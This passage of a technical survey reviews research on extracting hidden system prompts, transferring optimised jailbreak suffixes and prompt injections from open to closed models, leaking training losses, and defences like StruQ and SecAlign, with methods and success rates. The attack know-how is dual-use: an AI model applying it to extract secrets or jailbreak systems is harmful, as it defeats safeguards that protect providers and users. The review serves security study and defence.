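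To get enough system prompts for training, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write about 26,000 of them from the names and descriptions of real applications in OpenAI's GPT Store. They trained the inverter on 25,000 of these and tested it on others, on 29 real prompts from the store and on 103 of the role descriptions that Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito had used. GPT-3.5 was the target model. BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the last column, GPT-4o judged whether the recovered prompt would probably produce outputs similar to the original's:

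| System prompts | Cosine similarity (× 100) | BLEU | Token F1 | Judged to work alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 98.1 | 36.8 | 73.8 | 99.0% |
| Real, from the GPT Store | 89.9 | 6.4 | 37.6 | 65.5% |
| Role descriptions | 83.9 | 2.1 | 28.8 | 77.2% |

On real prompts, the inverter often recovered the general purpose but little of the wording. The researchers argue that cosine similarity best reflects the attacker's aim, since cloning an application doesn't require the exact words. But this measure tends to overstate success. In their test on the Llama chat model, handwritten queries averaged 85.8 without recovering any prompt exactly. GPT-4o's judgements are also unreliable. After further training on 50 role descriptions, the similarity for that collection rose to 92.0, while the share of prompts judged to work alike fell to 54.5%.

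The machine-written prompts had about 200 tokens, and output2prompt keeps to roughly that length. For originals averaging 433 tokens, it wrote guesses averaging 204, and BLEU fell to 14.0. It can also miss instructions that the answers don't reflect. The researchers give the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as a historical analyst until the user enters a certain keyword, and then as a technologist. An attacker who never enters the keyword recovers only the historian instructions. Similarly, the bicycle shop assistant's answers would show that it deals with parts, orders and returns, but an assistant that obeys its instructions never uses PEDAL20 in an answer, so output2prompt would have almost nothing to infer the code from.

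### Compact records of probabilities

An inverter could use more information if it had the probabilities for many tokens of an answer and not just the first. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, found a way to do this without storing the whole list each time. Just before choosing a token, the model has an internal state h, a list of D numbers. It gives token i the score wᵢ · h, where wᵢ is a row of the weights, and turns the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. That sum cancels out when two probabilities are compared:

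log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

Each such difference is a linear equation in the D unknown components of h. If the equations are independent, D of them determine h, so D + 1 probabilities contain as much information as the complete list. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers estimate that about 4,600 probabilities are enough, instead of 100,277. An attacker without the weights doesn't know wᵢ and wⱼ, but can still give the differences to an inverter. An attacker with the weights can solve the equations for h.

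The method, called PILS, records these numbers at each step as the model writes its answer. Later steps can reveal parts of the prompt that the first one doesn't. In one example, the word "afraid" in the hidden prompt became recoverable only after several steps, when the answer contained "fear". The table shows the share of hidden prompts that each method recovered exactly from Llama-2-7B-chat. In this test the prompts were the model's entire input, not system prompts:

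| Method | Information used | Prompts like those in training | Programming requests | Questions to an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Probabilities at one step | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| output2prompt | 64 text answers | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| PILS | Probabilities at one step | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| PILS | Probabilities at 64 steps | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

The extra steps account for the improvement, since PILS did no better overall than the older method when it had only one step. PILS did much worse on system prompts, with F1 scores of 38 for the role descriptions and 34 for prompts from the GPT Store. These rose to 51 and 44 after further training on 50 examples from each collection. Two English texts on the same subject share many tokens anyway, so PILS was still far from recovering the prompts. Nazir and colleagues suspect that safety training makes chat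 models less likely to reveal system prompts, and think a large collection of real system prompts would help train better inverters.

PILS also transferred badly between models. An inverter trained on Llama 2 7B had an F1 score of 38 on Mistral 7B Instruct, compared with 61 for output2prompt. Services can also block the attack by no longer letting users adjust token scores, and some already have.

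Other researchers have therefore continued to work with text alone. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) assumes that the attacker knows the weights, on the grounds that companies such as Qwen and DeepSeek publish the weights of models they also offer as web services. *PTP* (2026) compares how many responses different methods need and reports about 64 for output2prompt and one for the newest method.

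### Different prompts, different internal states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that the internal state after the last token is in theory enough to identify the whole input. A function is injective if it never gives the same result for two different inputs. Many parts of a transformer, the network design behind current language models, are not injective. Normalisation, for example, can rescale different lists of numbers into identical ones. But the theorem covers only lists that come from actual tokens, which are the only ones the model receives.

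The proof takes two different prompts, s and s′, and considers the squared distance between their last internal states, r(s) and r(s′), as a function of the weights θ:

d(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)|²

1. All the operations in the network are analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
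2. For any two prompts, there are weights that give them different states. One can, for instance, set the weights so that the last position copies information from the first token that differs. So d is not zero everywhere.
3. Before training, software picks the weights at random from a continuous distribution. The probability of picking weights at which d is exactly zero is therefore zero, just as a random point on the paper has no chance of falling exactly on the curve.
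4. A step of gradient descent, the usual method of training, can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it can't squeeze a region with volume into a set without any. The probability stays zero after any finite number of steps.

A finite vocabulary and a maximum input length allow only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the result holds for all of them. The theorem assumes exact numbers, but computers round. A state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives more possible prompts than that at a length of about 4,400 tokens. Some long prompts must therefore share a last state. Nikolaou and colleagues looked for such collisions by comparing 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, on several models. They also took the ten texts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each, which gave 343 billion pairs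 per model. They found no collisions in either test, even though some models in the first test had heavily rounded weights.

The paper also presents an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the text from the model's weights and the internal states at every position of one layer. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the algorithm can try different first tokens until the first state matches, keep that token and move on to the second. For the bicycle shop's 27 tokens, this takes at most 864,000 trials instead of 10^122. The algorithm uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first, which usually makes the search much shorter. SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B with heavily rounded weights, it recovered all 50 prompts of 10 tokens and tried 0.21% of the vocabulary on average.

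An ordinary customer can't do this, because the shop's website returns text and not internal states. If the service also returned enough probabilities, a customer with the weights could use the equations above to calculate the states from which the model wrote its answer. But those states are at positions after the system prompt, and SIPIT needs the states at the prompt's own positions. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a text efficiently from its last state alone. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that an input constructed to give nearly the same output generally needn't resemble the original, so an approximate match may not help either.

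SIPIT is a more realistic threat when the attacker runs part of a shared computing system or obtains cached internal states. Its inventors conclude that companies should protect stored states as carefully as the text itself. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes a related method that searches among continuous mixtures of tokens and chooses actual tokens only at the end of each search. The remaining error then helps show whether the recovered text is correct.

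### How many queries an attacker needs

A customer who sees only answers has to collect the information bit by bit. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, calculated a minimum number of queries from the mutual information I, the average number of bits that one answer reveals about what the attacker wants to know. Suppose the hidden text is one of K equally likely possibilities and the attacker accepts a probability ε of guessing wrong. Identifying the text takes about log₂ K bits, and N answers supply at most N × I, which leads to this bound:

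N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

If the attacker already knows that the shop's code consists of PEDAL and two digits, there are 100 possibilities. To be right 90% of the time, he needs at least 10 queries if each answer reveals half a bit of information about the code, and at least 498 if each reveals a hundredth of a bit. These minimums apply to every method, but the formula doesn't guarantee that any method can reach them.

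The paper's main claim is more general. To reach a failure rate of ε, an attacker needs about 1/ε queries when the answers reveal almost nothing about whether the attack is succeeding, and about log₂(1/ε) / I queries when each answer reveals a fixed number of bits, I. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, that means 1,000 queries in the first case and, at one bit per answer, 10 in the second. Kaneko and Baldwin state the 1/ε figure without deriving it. The logarithmic formula also can't be a minimum in every case, because an attacker who wants a single yes-or-no fact needs only one query if one answer settles it. For a long hidden text the formula does hold as a minimum, because the bound with K is then the stricter of the two.

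For two equally likely candidates, the paper describes a running version of the likelihood test that needs about as many queries, to within a constant factor, as the logarithmic formula gives. After each answer, the attacker takes the ratio of that answer's probabilities under the two candidates and adds its base-2 logarithm to a total. He stops when the total is at least 4.25 above or below zero, for an error rate of 5%. In the example of the shop's own brand, the three answers contribute 2.32, −0.15 and 2.58, for a total of 4.75, so he could stop after the third.

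Kaneko and Baldwin tested system-prompt extraction on five open models, three from the OLMo 2 series and two from Llama 4. They allowed up to 2,000 queries and counted an attack as successful if ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences, reached 0.80. GCG and PAIR, which uses a language model to rewrite the query, adapted to earlier responses. A third method only paraphrased 20 handwritten queries. The attackers saw either the answers alone or the answers with the scores behind the token probabilities, the model's written reasoning, or both.

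With the adaptive methods, doubling the number of leaked bits cut the number of queries needed by about half. Paraphrasing took far more queries and didn't follow this pattern. According to the paper's abstract, attackers needed about a thousand queries with text alone, about a hundred with the scores and a few dozen with the reasoning. These figures also cover jailbreaking and the recovery of deleted training material, so they don't measure prompt extraction alone. The researchers also estimated how much each response revealed about whether the attack had succeeded, rather than about the hidden text. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the general pattern than for the bound on extracting a particular prompt.

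Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, which makes the model's choice of tokens less random, reduced the leaked information and raised the number of queries. The researchers consider 0.3 outside the range that most products use.

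## 2023 to 2026: whether attack strings found on open models work on closed ones

An attacker without a closed model's weights can run a gradient search on open models and test whether the resulting string also works on the closed one. Most experiments of this kind measured jailbreaking, a few measured injection, and hardly any measured extraction.

### The results of 2023

To find strings that would transfer, Zou and colleagues ran GCG on several surrogates and several harmful requests at once, adding up the token-forcing losses:

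ℒ(x) = Σₘ Σⱼ ℒₘⱼ(x)

Here ℒₘⱼ(x) is the loss of surrogate m on request j when the attack string x follows it. In an invented example, one string has a loss of 0.5 on Vicuna-7B and 4.0 on Vicuna-13B, while another has losses of 1.2 and 1.5. A search on Vicuna-7B alone would keep the first string, but a joint search would keep the second because its total loss is 2.7 rather than 4.5. A joint search thus tends to discard strings that exploit a quirk of one model. The remaining strings affect all the surrogates but may still fail on a model outside the search.

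The surrogates were Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, versions of Meta's LLaMA that their developers had trained further on conversations with ChatGPT. Two searches with different random seeds produced two strings. A third search added Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B, which also descend from LLaMA. Each search used 25 requests and ran for 500 steps. The researchers then tried the strings on 388 new requests to five closed models. The table gives the jailbreaking success rates:

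| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| An order to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of the two Vicuna strings | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The string from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three strings in a row | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
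| Any of the above four strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The best-known figures are in the bottom row, where a request counts as a success if any of four attempts worked: each of the three strings alone, and all three joined together. For PaLM 2, the researchers sampled tokens at random, collected eight answers for each string and counted a success if one of them was harmful, so a single request could produce up to 32 answers. The paper's text gives higher rates than its table, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.

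Individual strings were less dependable. Putting all three in a row greatly raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which often failed to interpret the long input and returned a request for clarification. Adding Guanaco to the surrogates raised the rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4. An attacker can't tell in advance which choice will work best on a given target, but can improve a failed attempt by hand. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all then succeeded.

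Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. The companies have since replaced all five closed models, so the table's 2023 results are not a guide to current products.

### Thirteen open models

Providers can change a closed model or put filters in front of it without telling anyone, which makes failures hard to interpret. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, therefore studied transfer mainly on 13 open models. They repeated the searches on Vicuna-7B, on both Vicuna models, and on the Vicuna and Guanaco models together, three times each. They also subtracted the harmful answers that a model gives without any attack:

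ΔASR = max(0, ASR with the string − ASR without it)

ASR is the attack success rate. By this measure, the 34.5% on GPT-4 in the table above becomes 26.5 percentage points. The model Llama-Guard judged whether answers were harmful, replacing the list of refusal phrases used in the original scoring. The researchers also chose more varied requests, because 25 of the original requests contained the word "bomb".

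Strings from some sets of surrogates, but not all, had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average ΔASR was zero. Meade and colleagues measured this on the same 25 requests they had used in the search, which is an easier test than the 388 new requests used in 2023.

They linked the difference to the type of safety training. The two Gemma, two Llama 2 and two Starling models had received preference training, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that people or other models preferred in comparisons. The common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). The developers of the other models had relied on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, including refusals.

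A model can learn to refuse by imitation without becoming hard to attack. Meade and colleagues trained an ordinary Llama 2 model, which they called DistilLlama2-7B, on answers from Llama2-7B-Chat. It gave harmful answers to 0.2% of plain requests, averaged over five test collections, compared with 1.0% for Starling. But GCG strings optimised on it began to work within the first few steps, while the search on Llama2-7B-Chat was slow and often failed. Strings from other models also transferred more readily to several of the models trained by imitation.

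The researchers then searched for strings on the six preference-trained models themselves, running one search on each model and one on each of three pairs. None of the nine searches produced strings that transferred consistently. Strings didn't transfer reliably even between Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama2-13B-Chat. This is weaker evidence about transfer than it seems, because many of the strings hardly worked on the models they came from. For example, strings optimised directly on Llama2-13B-Chat had an average ΔASR of only 4 points on that model.

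Later search methods did better. Xu and colleagues' TAO, for instance, jailbroke Llama-2-7B-chat on every request in their main test. The resistance that Meade and colleagues found was therefore partly due to the limits of GCG and the 24 hours they allowed for each search. Preference training also can't be the whole explanation, because the strings transferred in both studies to GPT-3.5, which had received it, while OpenChat-3.5, which had not, largely resisted them. The open models also differ in size, origin and amount of training, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment.

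The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Zou and colleagues showed that transferable strings exist and reported the best of several. Meade and colleagues asked whether GCG finds such strings in most runs and whether the strings work on most other models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, and they don't claim that no string can defeat preference-trained models.

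### Better searches for transferable jailbreaks

Xu and colleagues used TAO to optimise one string on Vicuna-7B with 25 requests, then sent it to four closed models. It succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 30% each for GCG and its descendant I-GCG. TAO's rate was 8% on GPT-4 Turbo, 6% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 4% on Gemini 2 Flash. The test set included the 25 requests used in the search, which probably raised the rates. Every rate is a multiple of 2%, which is consistent with a test set of 50 requests. If so, TAO succeeded on two more requests than GCG on Gemini 2 Flash.

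Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models*, dropped the fixed target text. Their search counts any answer with the harmful meaning as a success, however the model words it. It builds a readable string one token at a time, keeping only tokens that the surrogate gives a probability above 1/τ, given the text so far. Because probabilities add up to 1, fewer than τ tokens can pass at each step, so setting τ = 20 leaves fewer than 20 continuations to consider instead of 32,000. The surrogate answers promising strings, and another model judges the meaning of the answers.

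With a 15-second search, strings from Vicuna-7B jailbroke Vicuna-13B 84.4% of the time, compared with 2.9% for GCG. Strings from Mistral-7B succeeded on Vicuna-13B 95.4% of the time, more often than strings prepared on Vicuna-13B itself (86.7%). In this case, a surrogate on which the search worked well was more useful than the target's own weights. The rates of about 99% on Guanaco-7B are almost no evidence that the attack works, because that model answered 97.3% of the harmful requests without any attack. For closed models, Lian and colleagues report success rates of 82.5% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 20.0% on GPT-4 Turbo, using the standard requests from HarmBench, a common jailbreaking benchmark.

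Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, removed the gradient from the search. Their algorithm, RAILS, works as follows:

1. It makes 1,024 copies of the current string and changes a random token in each.
2. It runs the surrogates on every copy and computes the loss from their output scores.
3. It continues from the copy with the lowest loss, but keeps a record of all the others. With several surrogates, it repeats these steps 600 to 1,000 times.
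4. It takes 100 strings from the record, 50 with the lowest losses and 50 from randomly chosen steps, and tests which of them really jailbreak the surrogates.
5. It sends up to 20 of the successful ones to the closed model.

The loss depends mostly on whether the surrogate would write the target text. Once the surrogate's most probable token differs from the target, every later token receives a large fixed penalty, so the search gains little by making the end of the text more probable while the model still refuses at the beginning. Hui and colleagues had dealt with a similar problem in PLeak by starting with short targets.

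RAILS compares losses rather than gradients, so each surrogate can use its own vocabulary. Nurlanov and colleagues could therefore combine Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen in a joint search. Its success rate was 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 51.2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, higher than any surrogate achieved alone. On Llama 2 with known output scores, the bare search succeeded on 42% of requests and GCG on 45%, a difference within the margin of error. Choosing strings from the record and testing them first raised the RAILS success rate to nearly 80%.

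### Injection on a closed model

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, tested whether prompt injections transfer between models. They had a language model split successful attacks from the online game Tensor Trust into beginnings, middles and ends, then recombined these parts with new instructions. They ran 20,000 combinations on the open model Qwen2.5-7B and trained a small classifier on its activations, or internal states, to tell successful attacks from failures.

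The classifier gives each prompt X an energy E(X), which should be low for promising prompts. The search picks a random token and lets BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, suggest a replacement. It then accepts the new prompt X′ with the probability:

min(1, e^(E(X) − E(X′)) × b_old / b_new)

Here b_old and b_new are the probabilities BERT assigns to the old and new tokens at that position. If the new prompt's energy is lower by 0.7, the first factor is about 2. If BERT also assigns the new token four times the probability of the old one, the second factor is 0.25, and the search accepts the change about half the time. The second factor corrects for BERT suggesting common words more often. The search also sometimes accepts a worse prompt, which lets it continue when no small change would improve the current one. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods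 that draw samples by making many small random changes.

Li and colleagues used five tasks to train the classifier. In one, the system prompt contained a secret key and forbade the model to reveal it, and in another it contained private details about a user. The other three had no secret to extract. The table gives the average injection success rates over all five tasks:

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B (surrogate) | Qwen2-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o-mini (closed) |
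|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 73.4% | 59.2% | 33.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 58.7% | 20.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| Recombined prompts before the search | 58.0% | 60.6% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 23.2% |
| The same after the search | 71.6% | 64.8% | 44.0% | 44.4% | 23.2% |

The search helped on the surrogate and on some other open models, but not on GPT-4o-mini, where the recombined human attacks were just as successful before it. GCG succeeded in more than half of its attempts on the surrogate, but its attacks almost never transferred.

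On two tasks that the classifier had not seen, the optimised prompts succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 33.8% of the time, up from 20.0% before the search. The handwritten attacks did almost as well, at 31.7%. Li and colleagues suggest that commercial providers may have hardened their models against common attack patterns, because the handwritten attacks scored 0% on the first five tasks. That would not explain why similar attacks worked nearly a third of the time on these two tasks.

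The classifier's energy value is only an indirect guide to whether a prompt will succeed. The energy formula adds up the classifier's scores for success and for failure, so a prompt with a high score for failure can also have a low energy. The researchers report a correlation of −0.98 between energy and success rate, but they calculated it from the averages of groups of prompts. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual prompts and makes a correlation look stronger.

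### How far the recent results reach

The table below collects the later results on closed models. The years are those in which the providers released the targets:

| Attack | Goal | Prepared on | Target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | jailbreak | Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 82% |
| | | | GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 8% |
| | | | Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | 6% |
| | | | Gemini 2 Flash (2024) | 4% |
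| Semantic Representation Attack | jailbreak | open model | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 82.5% |
| | | | GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 20.0% |
| RAILS | jailbreak | Llama 2, Vicuna, Qwen | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 82.9% |
| | | | GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 12.2% |
| | | | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 51.2% |
| RAILS | jailbreak | Llama 3, Vicuna, Qwen | GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 22.0% |
| GCG | injection | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 0.7% |
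| Activation-guided search | injection | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 23.2% |

Three different methods reached almost the same transfer rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and none exceeded 22% on GPT-4 Turbo. A high transfer rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has long been a standard target, is therefore weak evidence about transfer to stronger models. The rows are not directly comparable because TAO had one string for all requests, while RAILS could try 20 strings for each request.

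The paper's main comparison lists RAILS at 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo, but the GPT-4 Turbo rate comes from a different set of surrogates. Replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 raised the rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 12.2% to 22.0% but lowered it to 61.0% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 41.5% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. An attacker who doesn't know beforehand which surrogates work best can't get all three of the higher rates from one search. All the paper's transfer rates for RAILS match whole numbers of successes out of 41, so the test probably had only 41 requests. If so, successes on GPT-4 Turbo rose from five to nine, and an older transfer version of GCG, at 19.5%, had eight.

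The newest target in the table, Gemini 2 Flash, dates from December 2024, so these experiments give no transfer rates for closed models released in 2025 or 2026. The low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini may not hold for those models, because both the searches and the targets have changed. *LongPIBench* tested injection on GPT-5.6 in 2026, but with plain claims of authority, which need no surrogate.

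There is even less evidence on extraction. Hui and colleagues succeeded on Poe, but they did not know which models they were attacking. The only other transfer results on closed models that come close to extraction are those for the two secrets in the injection study, and that study's published averages combine them with other tasks.

### Why a string might transfer

Differences in tokenization can hardly explain why some attack strings transfer to closed models much better than others. A closed model usually splits a string into different tokens than the surrogate did, which could destroy the effect. But Nurlanov and colleagues found that 84.0% of the tokens stayed the same in strings from joint searches over several surrogates, compared with 81.1% in strings from a single surrogate, although on average only 49% of one model's vocabulary also exists in another's. Transfer to Gemini 1.5 Pro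 varied far more, from 4.9% with Vicuna alone to 51.2% with the best combination.

Overfitting is better supported as a reason why transfer fails. A long search may start to exploit details that only the surrogates have. In Zou and colleagues' run with four surrogates, success on closed models rose during the first half of the search and fell during the second, although the loss on the surrogates didn't get worse. In the RAILS experiments, strings of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama 2, while strings of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini. Longer strings give the search more freedom to fit the surrogate. But overfitting doesn't explain what the successful strings have in common.

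Zou and colleagues suggested that their strings did well on GPT models because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, a process known as distillation. If distillation causes transfer, strings from Vicuna should work better on ChatGPT's models than on others, and strings from a model trained on Claude's answers should help against Claude. The researchers found that strings from LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs transferred best, but this result was an average over several closed models, so it doesn't show a special advantage against Claude.

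In the RAILS results, the success rate with Vicuna as the only surrogate was 51.2% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 4.9% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With Llama 2, which Meta had trained mainly with human examples and ratings, the rates were 68.3% and 31.7%. Vicuna's strings were more specific to GPT-3.5, as the distillation explanation predicts. But Llama 2 was the better surrogate even for GPT-3.5, so a surrogate doesn't have to be trained on ChatGPT's answers to produce strings that work on it. DistilLlama2-7B also shows that a distilled model can give the same refusals as its teacher without having the same resistance to attack.

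A more general explanation is that models with similar internal representations have similar weaknesses, whether the similarity comes from distillation or from training on much the same text. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell et al., 2025) compared 20 open models and 33 jailbreaks. Jailbreaks transferred more often between models that represented harmless prompts similarly, and when they were strong on the original model. The researchers then trained models to imitate others on harmless prompts alone, and jailbreaks transferred better afterwards. This experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation because it changed the similarity deliberately.

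The strings' strength on the original model could also explain the puzzling result for the two Llama 2 chat models. The models are closely related, but the strings Meade and colleagues found on them were mostly weak. The injection study partly fits the explanation. GCG strings from Qwen2.5 succeeded about three times as often on the related Qwen2 as on the Llama models. Qwen2 was also easier to attack with the recombined prompts, but by a much smaller margin. An attacker can't use this knowledge directly, because he can't inspect a closed model's states to choose the most similar surrogate.

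*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) examines how attack strings work inside the model. Attention carries information from the request and the attack string to the template's markers just before the answer. The researchers found that GCG strings dominate this flow to an unusual degree, which reduces the influence of the harmful request. As this explanation predicts, strings that dominated the flow more strongly worked for more requests. Weakening the flow from the string at least halved the attack's success.

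These measurements cover one string on many requests to the same model, so they don't establish that the string would work on a different model. A string could plausibly capture attention in several models, because chat templates commonly put markers just before the answer. The attention explanation is also compatible with shared representations, since it describes how a string takes effect but not why two models react to it alike.

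### What a provider's interface gives away

An attacker can avoid the uncertainty of transfer if the closed service returns the probability of every token in the target text. The token-forcing loss depends only on these probabilities, so he can compute exactly how close each string came to success without knowing the model's weights. He still lacks the gradient, but the bare RAILS search, which doesn't use it, did about as well as GCG.

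An attacker without the weights needs many queries to make up for them. RAILS tests 1,024 strings in each step and needed an average of 173 steps for its first success on Llama 2, or about 177,000 strings for one request. On Vicuna it needed 12 steps, or about 12,000 strings. A provider could notice such a long series of nearly identical inputs. Many services that return probabilities give them only for the few most likely tokens, which may not include the one the attacker wants. Other automated attacks use only the text of the model's answers.

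*Fun-tuning* (Labunets et al., 2025) describes a less obvious source of the same information. Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training a private version on their own examples, and report the training loss so that customers can see whether the model is learning. For each example, this is typically the token-forcing loss of the desired answer divided by the number of tokens in that answer. If an attacker submits an example whose input contains a possible injection and whose answer is the output the attacker wants, the reported loss shows how well the injection works. In the earlier example of a three-token target phrase, the reported loss would fall from 1.54 to 0.84 when the middle token became more probable, and the attacker would know to keep the change.

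Labunets and colleagues used the losses from Google's fine-tuning service to guide a search for injections against Gemini models, and report success rates between 65% and 82% on a standard injection benchmark. Training normally alters the model, which would make later losses hard to compare. The method avoids this by using training steps so small that the model stays practically the same. The success rates were measured on the same models that supplied the losses, so they are not transfer rates. They show that withholding the weights gives limited protection when another part of the service returns a precise score. The models were early versions of Gemini, and a provider can change such an interface at any time.

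A provider can withhold probabilities, round the losses, report only averages over many examples, or forbid very small training steps. If the service averaged the loss over 100 examples, the drop from 1.54 to 0.84 in one of them would change the reported figure by only 0.007. Such measures make the search slower or more expensive, but they also restrict information that developers use for legitimate purposes. Developers use output probabilities to measure a model's confidence in a classification, rank possible answers and pass doubtful cases to a person. They need training losses to find faulty data, choose the size of the training steps and stop before the model merely memorises its examples. With only a coarse average, a developer whose fine-tuned model performs badly may have to repeat the whole training run to find out why.

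## 2024 to 2026: models trained to resist injection, tested with their weights known

Withholding weights and probabilities makes attacks harder to prepare, but the model remains just as likely to follow a planted instruction. Since 2024 several groups have used examples of injection to train models to follow the developer and the user and to ignore instructions in documents.

OpenAI trains models to resist injection with a method it calls the instruction hierarchy. Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained models to rank instructions by their position in the input, with the system prompt ranked highest and retrieved text, such as a product review, ranked lowest. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) name GPT-4o mini and the GPT-5 series as models that use this method in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*. OpenAI has not published these models' weights, so outside researchers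 have mostly studied open defences built on the same principle.

### Separate channels and preference training

The best-known open defences are StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, which Sizhe Chen, David Wagner and others developed one after another. StruQ reserves special tokens as delimiters between instructions and data. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developers start from a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions and train it on two kinds of examples. In some, the model follows a legitimate instruction and the data is clean. In others, the data also contains an instruction, which the model learns to ignore. At run time, a filter deletes the reserved tokens from all untrusted text, so someone who posts a pump review can imitate a delimiter but can't insert a real one. This resembles the parameterised queries that stop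 SQL injection, except that a database enforces the separation, while StruQ depends on what the model has learned.

SecAlign keeps the delimiters and the filter but trains with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. Meta-SecAlign is a later version, which Meta released as open models. Gong, Wang and Liu (2026), in *LOCALALIGN*, give an example of its training data:

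| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Trusted instruction | Decide whether the forecast is for a sunny or a cloudy day and answer true or false |
| Untrusted data | The forecast, with an added instruction to multiply a number |
| Preferred answer | "True" |
| Rejected answer | "98" |

Developers can make such pairs without human labels. According to Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, the software takes one task from a public collection and inserts a second, randomly chosen task at the beginning or end of its data. The undefended model then answers each task separately. Its answer to the first becomes the preferred answer y⁺, and its answer to the second becomes the rejected answer y⁻. Training minimises this loss:

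ℒ = − log σ( β [ log (P_θ(y⁺ | x′) / P₀(y⁺ | x′)) − log (P_θ(y⁻ | x′) / P₀(y⁻ | x′)) ] )

Here x′ is the input with the injection, P_θ gives the probabilities of the model being trained, and P₀ gives those of the undefended model it started from. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how close the trained model must stay to the undefended model.

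Suppose the undefended model, given the forecast with the injection, answers "True" 10% of the time and "98" 80% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the model answers "True" 60% of the time and "98" 20% of the time. The first ratio is now 6 and the second 0.25, which lowers the loss to 0.55. The loss falls because the model has improved on its starting point, even though it still obeys the injection 20% of the time.

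Handwritten attacks almost stopped working on models trained to resist injection. In tests reported in *TopicAttack* (2025), a plain injected instruction succeeded 53.6% of the time on undefended Llama-3-8B, but 3.3% of the time with StruQ and 0.1% with SecAlign. Adding an order to ignore earlier instructions raised the defended models' rates only to 4.2% and 0.2%. StruQ did less well on Qwen2-7B, where the plain instruction succeeded 12.8% of the time.

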